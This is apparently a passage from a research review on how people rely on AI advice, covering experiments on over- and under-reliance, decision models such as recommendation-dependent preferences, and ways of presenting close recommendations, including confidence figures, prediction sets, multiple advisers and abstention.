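People can also respond to a hard question by declining to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI changes this. In five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some participants could get advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got these details wrong.

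In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also tested the effect of financial incentives. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
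|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the fifth experiment the advice appeared automatically, and the results were much the same as when people had to request it. In the third experiment, when no money was at stake, participants' average confidence in their answers was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

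With money at stake, answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was at least 50%, which is Chow's rule with a deferral loss of 0.5. In the fourth experiment, the figures imply that people with AI lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without it. Money made people with AI more careful. They asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they declined to answer more often, but still far less often than people without AI.

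People with AI advice gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones, so the advice must have led them to miss some questions they would otherwise have got right. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record what each person would have answered before seeing the advice, so they can't say how often this happened.

Following the advice wasn't necessarily foolish. When the researchers gave the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models were often right on all but the hardest, so someone used to such models had some reason to expect good advice. It is still unclear whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right.

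### Expert teams with two AI advisers

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, found much lower error rates in a quiz tournament. The 23 experienced players formed nine teams, and each team worked with two AI systems at a time from a pool of 16. On the questions where players and AIs worked together, the players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw each AI's answer, confidence and explanation, and gave a final answer.

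The teams were right 43% of the time before seeing the advice and 82% afterwards, compared with 59% for a randomly chosen AI. They kept a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases where an AI offered the right one, and abandoned a right answer in 1.7% of cases where they had one.

| Situation | Wrong answers kept | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| The two AIs agreed | 0.7% | 0% |
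| The two AIs disagreed | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| The team was confident | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| The team was unsure | 1.1% | 8.8% |

Under-reliance came mostly from teams that were confident and wrong. It was worst when one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one. In those cases, teams kept the wrong answer 64.5% of the time.

However, the overall figures don't show that under-reliance was the bigger problem. When a team was right at first, at least one AI usually agreed, so the team had little reason to change its answer. When neither AI agreed, teams abandoned the right answer 12.9% of the time, although there were few such cases.

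The balance was different when teams had to decide in advance whether an AI could answer on its own. A team could mute an AI that kept making mistakes, and eight of the nine teams scored more points by doing so. Over-reliance was the more common error, with 73% of decisions to mute coming too late, after the AI had already made avoidable mistakes. Another 18% came too early. This under-reliance was less common but larger when it happened, averaging about ten questions in a round of twenty.

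### Why the results differ

Unsure people behaved similarly in the film and quiz experiments, although the results look contradictory. In about half the cases in the quiz tournament, players had no answer or little confidence in their own, and they adopted an AI's answer in 96% of those cases. The AI was right in 73% of them, so following it usually helped. People answering questions about films were just as willing to take an answer, but the answers they received were almost always wrong.

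The quiz players also had advantages that most people lack. They knew the subject, committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and could compare two AIs. They saw how well each AI did from round to round, and when the two disagreed, their success at picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), by contrast, people corrected wrong AI advice only about 40% of the time. An organisation can't assume that its own staff will match the over-reliance rate from one of these studies.

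### When the recommendation becomes a reference point

Someone can understand a recommendation perfectly and still follow it too often, because a mistake feels worse when it comes from ignoring advice. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this effect.

Suppose a doctor has to either order a test or send a patient home. An unnecessary test loses 1 point, and so does sending a sick patient home. Taking everything into account, including the system's advice, the doctor thinks the patient has a 40% chance of being sick. Sending the patient home loses 0.4 points on average and testing loses 0.6, so the doctor should send the patient home.

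Now suppose the system recommended the test, and the doctor would feel an extra loss of 1 point if they ignored the recommendation and the patient turned out to be sick. Sending the patient home would then feel like losing 0.8 points on average, so the doctor orders the test and gives up 0.2 points.

In general, such a doctor sends the patient home only if the chance of illness is at most

threshold = loss from an unnecessary test / (loss from an unnecessary test + loss from a missed illness + extra loss)

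If the first two losses are each 1, an extra loss of 1 lowers the threshold from 50% to about 33%. With or without the extra loss, a doctor who puts the chance of illness at 10% sends the patient home, and one who puts it at 60% orders the test. The extra loss changes the decision only between 33% and 50%, where sending the patient home would otherwise be better by at most a third of a point.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two sources for the extra loss. One is blame, since a doctor who misses an illness after ignoring a recommendation to test may face a lawsuit, while one who orders an unnecessary test rarely does. The other is *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. If the doctor treats the recommended action as the starting point and counts losses from there twice as heavily as gains, the threshold is again 1/3.

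They also consider people who dislike departing from a recommendation whether or not it is right. Suppose a manager in the running example has information the system lacks, and it turns A's 2-point lead into a 2-point lead for B. If departing from the recommendation feels like losing 3 points, the manager still takes A. Unlike a real switching cost, the manager's discomfort shouldn't count in the comparison.

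In the model, this effect is strongest when the outcome is hard to predict, and it can make decisions worse than they would be without a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess point to experiments in which people followed an algorithm more closely if they saw its advice before forming their own view. That fits the model, but the participants might instead have started from the algorithm's answer and adjusted it too little. Guo and colleagues describe another experiment, where people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, and showing the advice first made no clear difference to accuracy.

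### When advice stops people looking further

Advice can also affect a decision by changing how much people find out for themselves. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models someone who receives free advice from an AI, decides how much further investigation is worth the effort, and then acts.

In the main example, a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient who may be one of three types. Not treating is always worth zero.

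| Type of patient | Share of patients | Value of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 30% | 1 |
| Unsuitable for the treatment | 60% | −3 |
| Severely ill | 10% | 3 |

Without AI, the doctor investigates before deciding. Patients gain 0.364 points on average, and the doctor's effort is equivalent to 0.244 points.

Now suppose an AI identifies every severely ill patient without error. The doctor treats those patients, which is worth 0.1 × 3, or 0.3 points, averaged over all patients. Two-thirds of the remaining low-risk patients are unsuitable for treatment, and finding the suitable ones is no longer worth the doctor's effort. The doctor therefore treats none of them, including those the treatment would have helped. The average gain falls from 0.364 to 0.3 points, or by 17.6%.

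The doctor is following the usual rule for gathering information and is better off, since the result after subtracting effort rises from 0.120 to 0.3 points. A hospital that values the doctor's time as much as the doctor does should welcome the change, but one that cares only about patients' results should consider the AI harmful.

Chen and colleagues prove that, in their model, advice never lowers the average quality of decisions when there are only two possible truths, such as sick and healthy. Having only two options, like the doctor above, isn't enough for this guarantee. It also doesn't apply in the running example, where A could be better or worse than B by any amount.

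Overconfidence could also stop people from gathering useful information. In the running example, if a manager sees A recommended and therefore treats the error in A's lead as 1 instead of 10, a measurement worth 1.93 points will seem worthless. The jump in confidence among people answering questions about films makes this plausible, but Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether participants checked the advice elsewhere.

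### Missing evidence on narrow margins

None of the experiments described here varied the margin between a system's first and second options. The closest comparison is between quiz questions where the two AIs agreed and questions where they disagreed. Teams made both kinds of error more often when the AIs disagreed, but two AIs can disagree even when one answer is much more likely to be right than the other.

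Theory doesn't settle how people respond when a recommendation is only slightly better than the alternatives. In some of these close cases, people who discount advice will stick with their own choice when they should switch, and people who treat the recommendation as a reference point will follow it when they should overrule it. The two tendencies could partly cancel out, or one could dominate, depending on the person and the setting.

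Researchers could test these explanations by giving people recommendations with leads of 1, 5 and 20 points. They would need to vary the estimation error separately. Recording each person's first choice and any information they looked up would help to distinguish the explanations, and measuring the points lost would show which errors matter. The choice of participants also matters, because lay people may respond to a close recommendation quite differently from specialists with information of their own. The participants were lay people in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

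## Presenting a close recommendation to the person who decides

Designers have to present close recommendations before anyone has run those experiments. The table shows six ways to present the running example, in which A leads B by 2 points after correction and the error in that lead has a standard deviation of 10.

| Design | What the person sees | What it should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| One option | "Choose A" | A quick decision |
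| Confidence | "Choose A (58% likely to be better)" | More scrutiny of weak advice |
| Runner-up and margin | "A 52, B 50" | A chance for the person's own knowledge to change the choice |
| Set of plausible options | "A or B" | A short list that still contains the best option |
| Several advisers | "Three systems favour A and two favour B" | A warning when systems disagree |
| Abstention | "No advice available" | Fewer weak recommendations |

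### Confidence and the runner-up

Showing only the first option works well if the AI is much better at the task than the person. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 students ten difficult visual puzzles each. Students working alone got 25% right. Four other groups saw answers from an AI that was right on six of the ten, and they got between 54% and 61%. Three of those groups also saw an explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for every option, but none of these made a statistically significant difference. With only 20 students per group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

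The recommendation "Choose A" looks the same whether A leads by 2 points or 20. Adding a confidence figure may not lead to better decisions. In an early test in 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that seeing a model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it, but didn't make their final decisions more accurate.

The person deciding needs the margin and its error in points, because confidence alone leaves out the stakes. A system would report 58% confidence for both a 2-point lead with an error of 10 and a 0.2-point lead with an error of 1, although the expected loss is ten times as large in the first case.

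Cohen and colleagues' second comparison used law-school admission questions, with 80 students in four groups. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers and was again right on six of ten.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities for every option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
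| Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT-5's probabilities didn't help, perhaps because they were often very high for wrong answers. Its explanations helped a great deal. They covered each answer choice in a sentence or two, which may have made it easier to compare the first option with the others.

The pattern was different on the visual puzzles, where students who saw AI-written explanations corrected only 16% of the AI's errors, while those who saw probabilities corrected 38%. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the two groups saw answers from different models. Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers should match the kind of support to the task. A written argument is easier to check against a written question than against a pattern of shapes.

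They also tried using the margin to decide whose answer to count. If the AI's first option led its second by more than 10 percentage points, they counted the AI's answer, and otherwise the student's. This would have raised accuracy in the probability group from 60.5% to 69.5%. The students could see the same probabilities but rejected 24% of the AI's right answers, while the rule would have rejected only 5%. Showing people a margin doesn't guarantee they will use it well. But the result comes from only ten puzzles, so a few unusual ones could account for much of it.

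### Asking for the person's answer first

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs, which made people decide before seeing the advice, made them wait for it, or showed it only on request. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing advice and an explanation, but people liked the most effective designs least.

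Later experiments have often included such steps for all participants, so they can't show how much the steps help. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, which tested advice on used-car prices, made everyone look at each listing for at least 20 seconds, and they still followed most of the wrong advice.

In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 students answered visual puzzles and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer. The student and the AI disagreed in 206 trials. In an exploratory analysis of these trials, students adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their initial confidence was lowest and 35.9% when it was highest. This doesn't show that the confident students were stubborn. The reported percentages imply that the AI was right in 108 of the 206 trials, or 52%, so a student with a good reason for a different answer was often right to keep it.

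Explanations came last in this experiment. They raised students' confidence without improving their accuracy, which was 49.8% before the explanations and 48.8% after.

Asking the manager first also gives the designer an independent estimate to average with the system's. If the system scores A 2 points higher and an equally reliable manager scores B 6 points higher, the average puts B ahead by 2. The manager might never have made that estimate after seeing "Choose A".

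### A set of plausible options

A *prediction set* is a list of options that should contain the right one at a stated rate, such as 90% of the time. *Conformal prediction*, a common way to build these sets, uses past cases to decide how many options to include. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) notes that a higher rate requires larger sets. *Conformal Correction for Efficiency May be at Odds with Entropy* (2025) cites early studies of people using such sets, including *Conformal prediction sets improve human decision making* (2024) by Cresswell and colleagues.

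Whether a set helps depends on what the person can do with it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an expert who recognises the right answer whenever it is in the set, and someone who picks from the set at random. The table shows how these two users would do with Maria and Tom, the patients from the section on deferral, and with a third patient, Sara, whose diagnosis is clearer. It assumes that the probabilities are accurate and each set includes just enough diagnoses to reach 90%.

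| Patient | Probabilities of X, Y, Z | Set | Accuracy of always taking X | Expert's accuracy | Guesser's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 0.48, 0.46, 0.06 | X, Y | 48% | 94% | 47% |
| Tom | 0.48, 0.26, 0.26 | X, Y, Z | 48% | 100% | 33% |
| Sara | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | X, Y | 80% | 95% | 47.5% |

For Maria, the set helps an expert a lot, and a guesser loses only one percentage point by using it. For Sara, a guesser loses more than 30 points when the order is hidden. A designer can avoid that loss by marking the first option in the set.

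With only two options, a set gives the person little information. In the running example, the set is "A or B" at any rate above 58%, so the person learns that the system can't confidently separate the options but not which one is ahead.

### Adding more advisers

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 260 people make 50 predictions each about someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. Each participant got advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each of which was right in exactly 70% of cases. With three advisers instead of one, average accuracy on income rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on dating rose from 64% to 68%. Accuracy on reoffending did not differ significantly, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

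The next table shows how often people with three advisers abandoned a right answer when the majority was wrong, and how often they kept a wrong answer when the majority was right.

| Task | Right answers abandoned, 3–0 | Right answers abandoned, 2–1 | Wrong answers kept, 3–0 | Wrong answers kept, 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 79% | 40% | 10% | 54% |
| Reoffending | 58% | 25% | 46% | 69% |
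| Dating | 68% | 35% | 41% | 63% |

One dissenting adviser made people much less likely to follow the majority, whether it was right or wrong. After seeing a 3–2 split among five advisers, the closest match to a narrow margin, people were no more accurate than before on any of the three tasks and were less confident on two.

A 3–2 split is weak evidence. If five advisers are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, two of the majority's votes cancel the two dissenting ones. That leaves one vote, so the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser. A 4–1 majority would be right 93% of the time. Advisers that share training data tend to make the same mistakes, which makes even a large majority less informative.

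People can also read too much into agreement among a single system's verdicts. In the used-car experiment, 240 people judged whether asking prices were reasonable. Everyone saw an overall verdict from GPT-5.1, and half also saw two separate verdicts from it, one based on the photos and one on the specifications. The researchers chose the listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed.

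When the two verdicts agreed, seeing them made people follow right advice more often (80% of the time, up from 71%) but correct wrong advice less often (25%, down from 37.5%). When the verdicts disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference. So people treated agreement as evidence, though it wasn't, and didn't treat disagreement as a warning.

Overall accuracy still rose by 3.8 percentage points when the verdicts agreed, because the AI was usually right. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time, showing them that the verdicts agreed would make their decisions worse. The paper suggests showing separate verdicts only when they conflict and explaining what the conflict indicates about reliability, but nobody has tested this yet.

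### Withholding advice

If a system abstains when its advice is weak, people may also respond differently to the advice it does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment, *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026). They recruited 600 people and analysed the 455 who passed the checks. Each person made eight personal-finance decisions, choosing an answer before seeing the AI's response. Every question had two equally good options and some clearly worse ones.

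The AI gave one group advice on every question. The other group saw "No advice available" on two questions, which the researchers picked at random from the third to the sixth. On the last two questions, the AI recommended a good option that the person hadn't chosen, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it.

| Participants | Always given advice | Advice withheld twice | Difference |
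|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 points |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 points |

The advice was always right in both groups, and the researchers withheld it at random, so better advice can't explain the difference. The contrast between experts and others was significant, with a p-value of 0.016 in the main model, but the fall among non-experts alone was not significant. Because there were about three times as many non-experts, the two effects nearly cancel out in the full sample. People's responses to abstention depended on how expert they felt, and their actual accuracy didn't predict those responses.

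Withholding advice mainly kept the experts from losing interest. Among experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the experiment when the AI always gave advice, but rose from 61% to 67% when it sometimes abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, which experts rated about 20% lower when the AI sometimes abstained. But they estimate that lower effort raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, which leaves most of the 15-point difference unexplained.

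The group that always got advice also faced more contradiction. In the two cases where the AI would otherwise have abstained, it recommended one of two good options, even to people who had already chosen the other. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that this put experts off, but they had few experts to test this on.

Higher acceptance was harmless here because the advice was never wrong. With less reliable advice, the same change could increase over-reliance. "No advice available" would also be a poor message in the running example, because it doesn't show A's small lead or explain why the system gave no advice. A system could decline to recommend either option but still show both estimates, which might suit experts better.

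### When people follow advice only sometimes

A designer may also have to consider what people will do with the advice. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2026) show that when users follow only some recommendations and otherwise do what they usually do, the best recommendation can differ from the best action.

Suppose option A is worth 52 points if the staff also follow the system's advice at a later step, such as a monthly check, and 30 if they don't. Option B is worth 50 and needs no later step. If the staff do the check 80% of the time, A is worth 0.8 × 52 + 0.2 × 30 = 47.6 points on average, so the system should recommend B. It should recommend A only if the staff do the check at least 91% of the time.

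The same reversal can happen without a later step if people are more willing to accept one option than the other. Suppose A is worth 52 points, B is worth 50 and current practice is worth 40. The staff would accept A half the time and B 80% of the time, perhaps because B is closer to what they already do. Recommending A then gives 46 points on average, and recommending B gives 48. If the staff were equally likely to accept either, A would be the better recommendation. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that partial adherence doesn't change the best advice for one-off decisions when people are equally willing to follow any recommendation.

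In a simulation of machine maintenance where the operator's habit was never to repair anything, designing the advice as if the operator would always follow it lost up to 13% of the achievable value. It lost nothing if the operator followed the advice at least 88% of the time. A designer who knows only a range for the adherence rate can plan for the lowest rate in that range, which provably gives the best worst-case result. In a study at the online retailer Alibaba, warehouse workers often overruled the system's choice of box. Changing the recommendation for the orders that workers were most likely to overrule cut packing time by 4.5%.

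If the system recommends B without saying that A is slightly better, someone who would reliably do the monthly check loses 2 points and never finds out why. When the person can read a sentence or two, the system can state the condition: "A is slightly better if you do the monthly check. Otherwise, choose B."

### A sample message

The right message depends on both the margin and its error. If the error in A's 2-point lead were 1 point, one line would be enough: "Choose A. It is almost certainly better, by about 2 points." With an error of 10 points, the person also needs to know what would change the choice. The following wording is untested, so a designer should compare it with a plain "Choose A" before relying on it.

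> If you have to choose now, I recommend A, but it is a close call. A's estimated value is 52 points and B's is 50, and there is a 58% chance that A is better. The true difference is likely to be between 22 points in A's favour and 18 in B's. B is the better choice if you would lose more than 2 points by switching to A, or if B has an advantage worth more than 2 points that these estimates leave out. If you can wait, it is worth giving up as much as 1.9 points, including any loss from the delay, to get one more measurement as reliable as the current estimate. I would then recommend B if that measurement puts B ahead by more than 2 points.
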